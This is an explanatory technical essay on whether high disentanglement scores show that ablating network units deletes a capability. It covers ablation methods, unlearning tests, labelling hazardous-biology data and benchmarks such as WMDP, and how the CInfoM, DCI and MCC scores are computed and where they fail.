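# Do high disentanglement scores predict that ablating units removes a capability?

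## What must be shown before a capability counts as deleted

A disentanglement score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how far each unit of a neural network carries information about only one labelled property of the network's input. Researchers devised these scores to compare training methods that aim to produce internal codes people can read. They had previously judged such codes by eye (Carbonneau, Zaïdi et al., *Measuring Disentanglement*, 2020). A developer might also use the scores to remove an unwanted ability from a model. If some units of a language model dealt only with virology, the developer could switch them off before release to remove that ability and keep the others.

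Developers have reason to want some capabilities deleted. The knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), and the common safeguards leave that knowledge in place. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, and output filters both restrict what users see without removing the underlying ability. Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the computations inside neural networks. A model that fails a thousand virology questions may still answer the next one if it is worded differently. A measurement taken inside the network seems to offer a way around this problem.

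### Units, factors and capabilities

A unit is any part of a network whose activity an experimenter can measure and switch off. The smallest is the neuron, which computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a unit can also be an attention head, a larger part that moves information between positions in the text. A third kind of unit is a learned feature, a pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers often find these features by training a second network to break the first one's activity into recurring patterns.

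Theory does not settle how to divide a network into units. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the usefulness of any such division as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. The choice greatly changes the number of units. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five language models with two to four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models had between 234 and 1,188 units when counted as attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when counted as single neurons.

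A factor is a labelled property of the input or the task. In Carbonneau and colleagues' example of a collection of fruit photographs, the type of fruit and its colour are two factors. They are not statistically independent, since if you know that a fruit is a banana, you know a lot about its colour. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) used small images with one lit pixel. One factor was the region containing the pixel, and the other was the pixel's place within that region. They penalised their networks for high activity and large weights. When the two factors varied independently, each neuron came to depend on only one. When the researchers removed extreme combinations of the factors from the data, neurons began to depend on both. A unit that encodes more than one factor is a mixed unit.

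A capability is the ability to do a particular kind of task, roughly as Roland and colleagues informally define it. Predicting the next word of a virology paper is a capability, while whether a passage is about virology is a factor. The two are easy to confuse because both are labelled "virology", but a unit could respond to a passage's topic without helping to predict its text.

### Switching a unit off

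Ablating a unit means removing its contribution to the network's computation. Geiger and colleagues compare this to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers study what a brain region does by looking at the deficit that follows damage to it.

The simplest way to ablate a unit is to set its activity to zero whenever the network runs. Setting a neuron's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect on the output, but the change is stored in the model file, so a user who obtains the file cannot undo it by skipping the zeroing step.

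Zero is not always a neutral value, however. If a unit's activity is normally around 5 whatever the input, later layers rely on that steady background. Mean ablation replaces the unit's activity with its average over many inputs, which removes information about the particular input but keeps the background. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, took this average over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. They also describe resample ablation, which substitutes the unit's activity on another input drawn at random, and optimal ablation, which substitutes a constant tuned to do the least damage.

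The choice between zeroing a component and replacing its output with an average affects what a drop in performance means. Every head and block in a transformer reads from and writes to a shared channel, so zeroing an irrelevant one can push later ones outside their usual range of activity. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) uses this to explain why zeroing is more aggressive, and reports that a reduced model had to keep more of its components to perform well under zeroing. Some of the drop after zeroing may therefore come from disrupting later components rather than from losing what the zeroed one contributed. This problem is not always serious. Li and Subramani used zeroing for their main experiments and reached the same conclusions when they repeated them with averages.

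### What the score promises

The score is computed from a table of how much each unit's activity reveals about each factor. A unit scores highly if nearly everything it reveals concerns a single factor, and the overall score is the average over all units. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, call this property modularity and count it as perfect when every unit is informative about only one factor. If factors are correlated, as colour and type of fruit are, a unit that responds only to colour still reveals something about the type of fruit. Dorrell and colleagues designed a version of the score, conditional information-theoretic modularity (CInfoM), that discounts this indirect information.

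Completeness, which some researchers call compactness, measures how far each factor is encoded by only one unit, whereas modularity measures how far each unit encodes only one factor. A network can score high on one and low on the other. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on images of simple solid shapes. It scored 0.99 for modularity but far lower for compactness, because several units encoded the same factor. Anyone deleting that factor would have to find all of those units.

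The argument for using disentanglement scores in deletion is that if each unit contributes to only one capability, deleting the units for that capability should leave the others intact. When units contribute to several capabilities, every deletion either spares part of the unwanted one or damages something else. A high score seems to rule this problem out before anyone runs an ablation.

But the argument depends on a change of wording. The score measures what each unit *reveals*, and the conclusion concerns what each unit *does*.

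### Encoding a factor and using it

A unit encodes a factor if an observer can read the factor from the unit's activity. The network uses that information if its output depends on it. Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the factor from the activity. To test for use, they must intervene by changing the activity and seeing whether the output changes.

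Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran both tests on an image model trained to count black squares and rectangles. Their units were positions in the image rather than neurons. In the last layers, probes could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy from the positions that held objects. Yet when the researchers replaced the activity there with activity from an image with a different count, the model's answer stayed the same, so it did not depend on that information. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only weakly from the object positions, but moving the activity of one square from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two, although the square looked identical in both.

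This was a single small model on an artificial task, so the result doesn't show how often models encode information without using it. Work on language models suggests that the problem also occurs outside counting squares. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2020) erased properties such as part of speech from a model's internal representations and measured how its word predictions changed. They found that a property could be easy to read from the representation but unimportant to the prediction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for learned features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output substantially more often than ablating an equal number that mattered only to the probe.

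Both kinds of mismatch are a problem for deletion. Someone who selects units by what they encode may ablate units that the output didn't depend on and leave intact those that it did.

### Four claims in one

"The capability is deleted" combines at least four claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others open:

1. The capability depends on the chosen units.
2. The units that remain cannot supply it.
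3. The model's other abilities survive.
4. Further training does not restore the capability cheaply.

Testing whether a capability has been deleted requires two datasets. The forget set covers the capability to be removed, and the retain set covers the abilities to be kept. In one experiment in *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues used children's stories. They put every story containing "forest", "tree", "woodland" or one of their plurals in the forget set, which made up a fifth of the training data, and all other stories in the retain set.

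The easiest claim to test is that the capability depends on the chosen units, but the test needs a control because removing any tenth of a network will hurt most tasks. Li and Subramani therefore compare the damage from ablating the chosen units with that from ablating a random set from the rest of the network, matched for size and mix of heads and blocks. The control mattered for a Boolean logic task, where largely the same heads and blocks appeared important from one example to the next, but ablating them did little more harm than ablating the random set.

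Even a large drop in performance does not show that the remaining units cannot do the task. Networks can often produce the same behaviour in more than one way, and later layers sometimes compensate for an ablated part. Barez and colleagues warn that a pattern of activity that controls whether a model refuses requests may be only one of several internal representations of refusal. Researchers who study circuits, the small sets of parts behind particular behaviours, often check whether the chosen units are sufficient to produce the behaviour by themselves. Passing this check does not show that ablating those units would remove the capability, because a separate set of units may also be sufficient.

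A better test looks for leakage, which is any information about the removed capability, or skill at it, that remains in the kept units. Cloud and colleagues did this with a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the images. They trained it with gradient routing, which uses each example's label to determine which parameters that example may update, to try to confine information about the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers. They then trained a new decoder on the other half alone. Its reconstructions of the digits 0 to 4 were nearly constant, which is good evidence that this half held little information about them.

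Whether other abilities survive must be shown separately. Geiger and colleagues count the erasure of a concept as successful only if the associated behaviour degrades and other behaviours do not change. The heads and blocks that Li and Subramani identified for six tasks mostly met the first condition but not the second. Heads and blocks can be necessary for a task simply because they are necessary for almost everything. Under one of the two selection methods, ablating a task's own set reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the sets for other tasks did. Under the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. For single neurons, the differences were much larger, at 29.4 and 26.8 points.

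The claim about further training is needed because poor performance has two possible causes. The mechanism behind the capability may be gone, or it may be intact but cut off from the output. Cloud and colleagues reserve the term "robust unlearning" for the first case. Researchers distinguish the two with a relearning test, in which they train the altered model on a small amount of forget data and measure how much of the capability returns. A model that must learn the subject again should improve slowly, while one with a blocked mechanism may need very little training. In the story experiment, with the whole forget set labelled, the researchers tested a method of post-hoc unlearning (changing a model after training so that it loses a capability). Before retraining, it produced the worst predictions on forget stories of all the methods compared, which would have made it look like the best deletion.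 Retraining on 64 of those stories undid most of the effect.

### The model that never saw the data

The usual way to judge whether a capability has been deleted is to compare the ablated model with a data-filtered model, which is trained from scratch without the forget data. Deletion has succeeded, on this standard, if the ablated model does no better than the filtered model on the forget set, does about as well on the retain set, and takes about as much retraining to recover the capability. The standard doesn't require zero performance on the forget set, because general skill carries over to subjects a model was never trained on. For example, Cloud and colleagues note that digit-compressing networks trained on only half of the digits can reconstruct the other half with low error.

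Roland and colleagues quantified the comparison by measuring how far through training an ordinary model, trained on everything, was when it predicted equally well. In their experiment with children's stories, a filtered model that had never seen stories about deadlines scored 65% on them, meaning it predicted them as well as the ordinary model did 65% of the way through training. It scored 99% on a category of stories included in its training. An ablated model that scored 65% on deadline stories would therefore have lost roughly everything a model gains from training on them.

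In their larger experiments, Roland and colleagues retrained every model on the same amount of data, 512 text sequences or about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and recorded its best result. They present this limit as a model of an attacker with limited means, and expect that with much more data or computing power even a filtered model would partly recover. No deletion method can guarantee that a capability will never return, since a network can always learn it again. A more useful test is whether an attacker can restore the capability after ablation with less retraining than learning it from scratch would take.

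Filtering works only as well as the training data is labelled. When Roland and colleagues labelled just half of the data and treated the rest as harmless, the filtered models reached 85% on subjects they were supposed to lack. Knowledge that has several sources poses a deeper problem. Cloud and colleagues observe that a model trained without any text on biological weapons might still learn enough from general biology to help build one, in which case matching the filtered model would prove little. The standard is also expensive, because each combination of capabilities needs its own training run. Researchers can afford this in small experiments, but a developer who had already trained a filtered version of a frontier model could release that version and would have little need to ablate anything.

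## Choosing labels for a capability that has no ground truth

Researchers developed disentanglement scores on synthetic images whose factors they knew. A program picks a shape, a colour and a size, then draws the picture. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, describe this formally as sampling the factors *z* and then computing the observation *x* = *g*(*z*), where *g* is the drawing process. The labels are the program's settings, so nobody has to judge what the picture shows.

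Nothing comparable exists for virology, because nobody set a variable called "virology" before writing a paper on vaccine storage, a news report on bird flu or a textbook page on the enzymes that copy DNA. Someone has to decide afterwards which of these count, and competent biologists could disagree. The resulting label still describes the text rather than a capability of the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for removing knowledge from language models, names the lack of a tractable ground truth as one reason this removal is hard to evaluate. Developers therefore use substitutes for ground truth.

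### Text written to order

One substitute is to generate the text along with its labels. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences of known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) came closer to labelling a capability in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They had a language model translate synthetic children's stories from English into Spanish, trained a small model on both versions, and tried to remove its ability to predict Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could mislabel a chosen share of the Spanish ones and measure the effect.

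Choosing a capability with certain labels makes the test less realistic. Spanish text contains many words that never occur in English, while virology shares most of its vocabulary and methods with the rest of biology. A technique that cleanly separates two languages may fail to separate virology from immunology.

### Word lists and topic classifiers

The easiest way to label text that people wrote for their own purposes is with a list of words. Cloud and colleagues picked out their forest stories this way. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this at the scale of a real training run, to train language models of 6.9 billion parameters without text that might help someone build a biological weapon. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on potentially hazardous biology, ended up with 6,178 terms, and flagged any document that contained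 at least two.

The list includes several families of virus, but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that molecular biologists use routinely. It therefore catches many harmless documents. It also misses any document that describes a dangerous procedure in everyday words.

A topic classifier, a smaller model trained to sort documents by subject, can take context into account. O'Brien and colleagues passed flagged documents to one in some of their training runs. Its expert-labelled examples were all scientific papers, so it might not have recognised the same knowledge in a lecture or an exam question. They tried to correct for this by having a language model rewrite papers in those styles. Someone must also choose the confidence score at which the filter removes a document. On a scale from 0 to 1, a cut-off of 0.0105 removed about 5% of the documents in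 the last stage of training, while a cut-off of 0.5 removed about 2%.

Shilov and colleagues also used topic labels, but they labeled whole Wikipedia articles. An article's label is weak evidence of what each part covers. An article on a war might include a paragraph on anthrax, and a biology article might be mostly about the life of a botanist.

### What 44% precision means

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, reports 44.02% precision and 98.21% recall for its word list. Shilov and colleagues attribute these figures, rounded to 44% and 98%, to the paper's hazardous-biology classifier. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous documents that the list flags. Out of 1,000 flagged documents, about 440 would be hazardous and 560 would not, and the list would have missed about 8 other hazardous ones.

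Both figures depend heavily on the test documents. Hazardous documents made up about 36% of the test data, so flagging documents at random would have given a precision of about 36%. Ordinary web pages are a harder case. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, to label roughly 75,000 web pages that the list had flagged, and it labelled only 8,538 of them hazardous. If those labels are right, the list's precision on ordinary web pages is about 11%.

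The recall figure is probably too high as well. The list had already flagged all the web pages in the test, so only scientific papers and rewritten versions of those papers could count as misses. The test left out web pages that explained a dangerous technique without using at least two of the listed terms.

Errors like these can lead a researcher to the wrong units. A unit that responds only to hazardous biology would be inactive on 560 of the 1,000 documents the word list flagged, so it would look like a poor match for the labels. A unit that responds to laboratory vocabulary in general would be active on nearly all of them and look like a better match, so the researcher would ablate that unit instead.

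### Questions instead of documents

A question set comes closer to a capability because it tests what the model can answer. The best known for this purpose is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions. Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) had academics and technical consultants write the questions, and left out the most dangerous knowledge because publishing it would help attackers. The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous kind, closely related to it or a component of it.

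To test this indirect approach, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This is fair evidence that WMDP tracks knowledge of more hazardous facts, although the withheld questions came from the same writing process and had the same format.

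Li and colleagues meant a low score to suggest that a model lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it might be unable to combine facts into a working plan. Later work has found problems with both high and low scores.

Models can score well on multiple-choice tests by using test-taking tricks. O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models the answer choices without the questions, and all three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Their own model, trained on unfiltered data, scored 73% on the 405 questions and 43% on the other 868. A unit that helped the model spot plausible-looking answers could easily be mistaken for a virology unit.

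A model can score low on a test and still have the knowledge being tested. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two unlearning methods. NPO trains a model away from its original predictions on hazardous text, and RMU pushes the model's internal activity on such text towards a random pattern. Accuracy on WMDP fell to 28% after NPO and 27% after RMU, both close to guessing. When the models wrote free-form answers, the original model conveyed the correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 2% after NPO and 16% after RMU. NPO's lower figure isn't clear evidence that it deleted the knowledge, because it also partly broke the model's ability to write sensible text.

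A benchmark's question format can also leak into the labels. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks, examined a method that used a classifier to tell WMDP questions from harmless ones. The testing software introduced each question with its subject, and the harmless subjects often had names such as "college biology". The classifier had learned to rely on the word "college". When Thaker and colleagues removed the introduction, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than guessing. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, likewise found that many unlearning evaluations rely on spurious correlations.

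Thaker and colleagues also trained their own classifier on the documents that accompany WMDP. It did no better than chance at recognising WMDP's questions, probably because scraped articles look so different from multiple-choice questions. Labels from documents and labels from questions may therefore pick out different units even when both are called "hazardous biology".

More recent criticism concerns the difference between recalling facts and using them. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that WMDP tests only the recall of hazardous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, says that score differences on the chemistry questions do not directly establish differences in operational capability. High scores are common. The four open-weight models compared in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) answered between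 78% and 86% of the biology questions correctly.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps in a laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to do tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the leading language models of mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

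The benefit was much clearer on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Both experiments measured people working with models, and models have improved since mid-2025, so neither measures a current model's knowledge. But they show that "virology capability" could mean recalling facts, solving problems on a computer or guiding someone through laboratory work. WMDP tests only recall, so a developer who removes what it measures has no evidence about the other two.

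### Abilities that nobody listed

A disentanglement score compares units only with the factors on the label list. If a unit helps with both virology and French, but French has no label, the unit can count as perfectly specialised. Adding a label for French could lower the score without any change to the network, so a score of 0.95 means little without the list of labels.

Tests run after a deletion have the same limitation. Thaker and colleagues compare published results for the model Zephyr-7B before and after RMU. Its average on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about what guessing would give. These were ordinary academic questions that a developer would probably want the model to answer. If the retain set had left out virology, the deletion would have looked almost harmless.

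Labels can also fail when a question belongs in both categories. Thaker and colleagues took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the hazardous documents. The correct answer remained, and the original model generally did slightly better than before. After RMU, the model's accuracy across all subjects dropped by 28%. The benchmark had labelled every question as either to be forgotten or to be kept, so its own tests could not have exposed this damage.

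### Two factors or four

Even a complete list of labels is not the only possible one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with an electrical circuit in which current flows through a resistor. Instruments can measure four quantities: the temperature *T*, the resistance *R*, the current *I* and the voltage *V*. Two physical laws connect them:

*R* = *R*₀(1 + *α*(*T* − *T*₀)) and *V* = *IR*

Here *R*₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature *T*₀, and *α* measures how quickly resistance changes with temperature. Suppose the resistance is 100 ohms at 20°C and rises by 0.4% of that value per degree. At 45°C it is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.1 amperes gives a voltage of 11 volts. The temperature and current determine the resistance and voltage, so the circuit has four measurable quantities but only two degrees of freedom.

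Suppose one unit of a network tracks the voltage. If the label list contains only temperature and current, the unit depends on both and counts as mixed. If the list contains voltage and resistance, the unit matches one label exactly, and any information it carries about resistance comes from the correlation between the two. The network is the same in both cases. Listing all four quantities does not solve the problem, because redundant labels distort some scores. Joshi and colleagues built artificial codes in which each unit recovered exactly one factor, and one widely used score still dipped when one factor was a fixed function of another.

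The same choice of levels arises in biology, although without exact laws. WMDP-Bio divides its questions into six categories. One covers reverse genetics, which includes rebuilding viruses from their genetic sequence, and another covers viral vectors, which are viruses that carry genes into cells. A unit that helped a model reason about viral genomes would probably serve both. It would count as mixed if the labels were the six categories, but as specialised if virology were a single label. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level depends on the task and that the representation alone cannot determine it. A developer who wants to delete a capability must therefore decide what to remove before computing the score.

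### Good enough for which decision?

A practical developer might reply that labels need only be good enough to lead to the right decision. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues support this. They trained a model from scratch after discarding every document that the word list flagged, even though most of the flagged web pages were probably harmless. Accuracy on the 868 harder WMDP questions fell from 43% to 35%. When the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, about the level of chance. The average on four general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%.

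The labels were good enough there because a developer who wrongly discards a web page can train on another one. Wrongly ablating a unit, however, removes whatever else that unit did. The labelling errors also fall mostly on neighbouring parts of biology, which a precise deletion has to leave intact. Crude labels may therefore serve a developer who is willing to lose much of biology, but they are a poor guide for one who wants to remove virology and keep immunology.

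The developer also needs a second kind of label to check the result. If the same word list selects the units and supplies the test documents, its mistakes will affect both, and the ablation will seem more precise than it is. When O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the knowledge would return, they avoided part of this problem by retraining their models on hazardous papers but measuring recovery with questions.

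The four claims about deletion have different requirements for labels. The hardest claim to support is that the remaining units cannot supply the capability, because it covers every way of using the knowledge, including ways that nobody labelled. Generated text can come close to supporting this claim, since the researcher controls everything the model learned, but the result applies only to the artificial ability.

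| Kind of label | The capability depends on the chosen units | The remaining units cannot supply it | Other abilities survive | Retraining does not restore it cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Good support, for the artificial ability | Good support, within the generated data | Good support, within the generated data | Good support, for the artificial ability |
| Word list | Weak, since many flagged documents are about something else | None, since unflagged documents may contain the knowledge | Weak, since neighbouring subjects end up in the forget set | Supplies text for retraining, but a poor measure of recovery |
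| Topic classifier | Moderate, for predicting text on the topic | Little, since relevant passages occur under other topics | Moderate, if neighbouring topics have their own labels | Supplies text for retraining and a rough measure of recovery |
| Question set | Moderate, for recalling facts | Partial, if open-ended questions also fail | Only for subjects that the questions cover | Measures recovery, but needs separate text for retraining |

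## Computing a disentanglement score and checking that it is sound

After choosing labels, a researcher computes a disentanglement score by recording each unit's activity on the labelled examples and applying a formula that turns the labels and activity into one number. Different formulas can give very different scores for the same network. A developer who reads a score of 0.9 needs to know which formula produced it and what a useless network would score.

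### CInfoM step by step

CInfoM and its predecessors are based on mutual information, which is defined using entropy. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. The mutual information *I*(*z*; *s*) between a unit's activity *z* and a factor *s* is the number of bits by which knowing the activity reduces uncertainty about the factor. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also captures curved relationships, such as when a unit is active at both extremes of a factor and silent in between.

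Dorrell and colleagues begin with a conditional version of this quantity. For unit *j* and factor *i*, they compute how much the unit would reveal about the factor to someone who already knew all the others:

*I*(*z*ⱼ; *s*ᵢ | *s*₋ᵢ) = *I*(*z*ⱼ; *s*) − *I*(*z*ⱼ; *s*₋ᵢ)

Here *s* means all the factors together, and *s*₋ᵢ means all of them except factor *i*. Dividing by *H*(*s*ᵢ | *s*₋ᵢ), the uncertainty about factor *i* that remains once the other factors are known, gives a value between 0 and 1. An entry of 1 means that the unit's activity removes all the remaining uncertainty.

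This gives a table with one entry for each pair of unit and factor. For each unit, Dorrell and colleagues divide the largest entry by the sum of the unit's entries. They average these ratios over all units and rescale the average, where *d* is the number of factors:

CInfoM = (average ratio − 1/*d*) / (1 − 1/*d*)

Suppose a network has three units and two factors:

| Unit | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Largest entry divided by sum |
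|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ratios average 0.733. With two factors, 1/*d* is 0.5, so the score is (0.733 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.47.

A unit's ratio does not depend on the overall size of its entries. If unit C had entries of 0.05 and 0.05, the score would still be 0.47, so a nearly uninformative unit counts as much as a highly informative one. The average also doesn't show how the mixing is distributed across units. A network can score 0.95 with 100 slightly mixed units or with 95 perfectly specialised units and 5 completely mixed ones.

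A score of 0 is the lowest possible score, not the one to expect by chance. A unit scores 0 only when it is equally informative about every factor, and noise rarely produces exact ties. Suppose a unit is unrelated to both factors, but coincidences in the sample give it entries of 0.0004 and 0.0001. Its ratio is 0.8, the same as unit B's.

Suppose a unit is pure noise, switching on and off at random, and two independent factors are each present in half the examples. If a researcher estimates the information by counting and leaves out the conditioning, the unit's ratio will average about 0.82, which rescales to 0.64. Collecting more data does not lower this average, because it shrinks both entries in proportion. Hsu and colleagues, whose InfoM score Dorrell and colleagues extended, remove inactive units before averaging, but this does not exclude noisy units, because they are active.

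### Why correlated factors need conditioning

InfoM follows the same steps as CInfoM but uses plain mutual information, divided by the factor's entropy *H*(*s*ᵢ). This works when factors are independent. Suppose instead that two labels, one for viruses and one for vaccines, each apply to half the passages in a dataset and agree on 90% of them. Each label has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing one leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other, so their mutual information is 0.531 bits.

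A unit that is active exactly when a passage is about viruses carries 1 bit of information about the virus label and, because the two labels are correlated, 0.531 bits about the vaccine label. Its ratio is 1/1.531, or 0.653, which rescales to about 0.31. InfoM therefore scores a perfectly specialised unit as if it were badly mixed.

With conditioning, the vaccine entry becomes 0, because the unit gives no further information about vaccines once we know whether the passage is about viruses. The virus entry is 1 (0.469 bits out of a possible 0.469). The ratio and the score are both 1.

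Conditioning also detects a kind of mixing that plain mutual information misses. For example, a unit might be active when a passage has exactly one of two independent properties, each present in half the passages. Its activity is independent of each property taken separately, so both plain entries are 0 and the ratio is undefined. But if you know one property, you can infer the other from the activity, so both conditional entries are 1 and the unit correctly scores 0.

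Conditioning requires more data, because only passages on which the two labels disagree can show which one a unit follows. Out of 1,000 passages, about 100 meet this condition if the labels agree 90% of the time, and about 10 do if they agree 99% of the time. Adding labels also increases the amount of data needed, because the formula uses the information a unit carries about all factors jointly. Ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 possible combinations, so a dataset of 1,000 passages can't include every one.

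If the other factors fully determine a factor, *H*(*s*ᵢ | *s*₋ᵢ) is 0 and the division is undefined. This would happen if a researcher listed all four quantities of the resistor circuit, so they would have to remove the redundant labels before computing the score.

Dorrell and colleagues report CInfoM alongside a measure of how strongly the factors depend on one another. This measure is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when one factor determines all the rest. It is 0.531 for the virus and vaccine labels. Reporting both numbers lets a reader see how correlated the factors were in the data used to compute the score.

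### Estimating information from a sample

The formulas require exact probabilities, but in practice researchers have to estimate them. If a unit takes only a few distinct values, they can count how often each value occurs with each label. For continuous activity, earlier researchers usually sorted the values into bins and then counted. Hsu and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the choice of bins, so they instead use a method based on the distances between each sample and its nearest neighbours. Dorrell and colleagues use a similar method but restrict CInfoM to factors with distinct values, such as a yes-or-no label for virology.

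Information can also be present in a form the network cannot use. In some of Dorrell and colleagues' experiments, the network could read its units only through a linear layer, which computes weighted sums. For these experiments, they replaced mutual information with the amount of information a linear model could extract.

Hsu and colleagues combine InfoM with two other scores under the name InfoMEC. InfoE, for explicitness, measures how well a linear model predicts each factor from all the units together. InfoC, for compactness, is their measure of completeness. It is calculated like InfoM, but by factor instead of by unit, dividing each factor's largest entry by the sum of its entries across units. For the three-unit table above, this gives 0.35. Language models have far more units than labeled factors. When a network has more active units than factors, it cannot be both perfectly modular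 and perfectly compact, and Hsu and colleagues prioritize modularity.

### Scores based on prediction and correlation

DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) is a widely used alternative. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) train one model per factor to predict that factor from all the units, then record how important each unit was to each prediction.

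DCI disentanglement converts each unit's importances into shares that add up to 1 and measures the entropy of those shares. A unit that matters to only one factor scores 1, and a unit that matters equally to all of them scores 0. The overall score is an average weighted by importance, so a unit that contributes little to any prediction has little effect on it, unlike in CInfoM. If the numbers in the three-unit table were importances, DCI disentanglement would be 0.27, compared with 0.47 for CInfoM, and the difference would come entirely from how the two scores are calculated.

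Completeness uses the same calculation for each factor across units. A factor scores 1 if only one unit contributes to predicting it and 0 if every unit contributes equally. The same table gives a completeness score of about 0.17. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are, and so whether the units contain information about the factor at all.

The choice of prediction model can change the disentanglement score substantially. Eastwood and Williams tested networks on computer-generated pictures of a teapot that varied in viewing angle and colour. Two of the networks scored 0.66 and 0.75 with a linear model but 0.90 and 0.91 with an ensemble of decision trees, so the difference between them almost disappeared.

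A code can have a low DCI score even when no information is missing. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) describes a code in which every unit is a weighted sum of all the factors and carries the same amount of information about each. A linear model can recover every factor perfectly, yet disentanglement is 0. The paper also warns that some importance measures average a unit's contribution over many examples, so a unit that improves some predictions and worsens others can have an average importance of 0 even though the model uses it.

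To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a researcher calculates the absolute correlation between every unit and every factor, pairs each factor with a different unit so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and averages the correlations over the pairs. This requires no prediction model. MCC measures whether each factor has a unit that tracks it closely. It depends only on the paired units, so in a model with 229,376 neurons and six labelled factors, the other 229,370 neurons could all be mixed without lowering the score.

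### Stress tests with known answers

Joshi and colleagues built codes by hand, so they knew which ones were mixed, and then changed one condition at a time to find out when such scores go wrong.

In one test they kept a mixed code fixed and made the factors more strongly correlated. MCC rose towards 1 although the code had not changed. A small example shows why. Let one unit be the first factor plus half the second, and another unit be the second factor plus half the first. If *ρ* is the correlation between the factors, and both factors vary by the same amount, each unit's correlation with its main factor is

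(1 + 0.5*ρ*) / √(1.25 + *ρ*)

For independent factors, this score is 0.89, which is high for units with so much mixing. It reaches 0.99 when *ρ* is 0.9, because the two factors are then so alike that a blend of them closely resembles either one. DCI disentanglement separated mixed codes from unmixed ones more clearly, but it fell nearly to 0 even for moderately mixed codes, which made them hard to tell apart from codes that had lost the factors altogether.

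Another test used codes of pure noise, unrelated to the factors. With as many units as factors and twice as many samples as units, MCC was 0.83. With ten times as many samples as units, it was still about 0.3. MCC picks the best match for each factor from many candidates, and in a small sample some candidates match by chance. Joshi and colleagues recommend treating MCC as unreliable when there are fewer than ten samples per unit.

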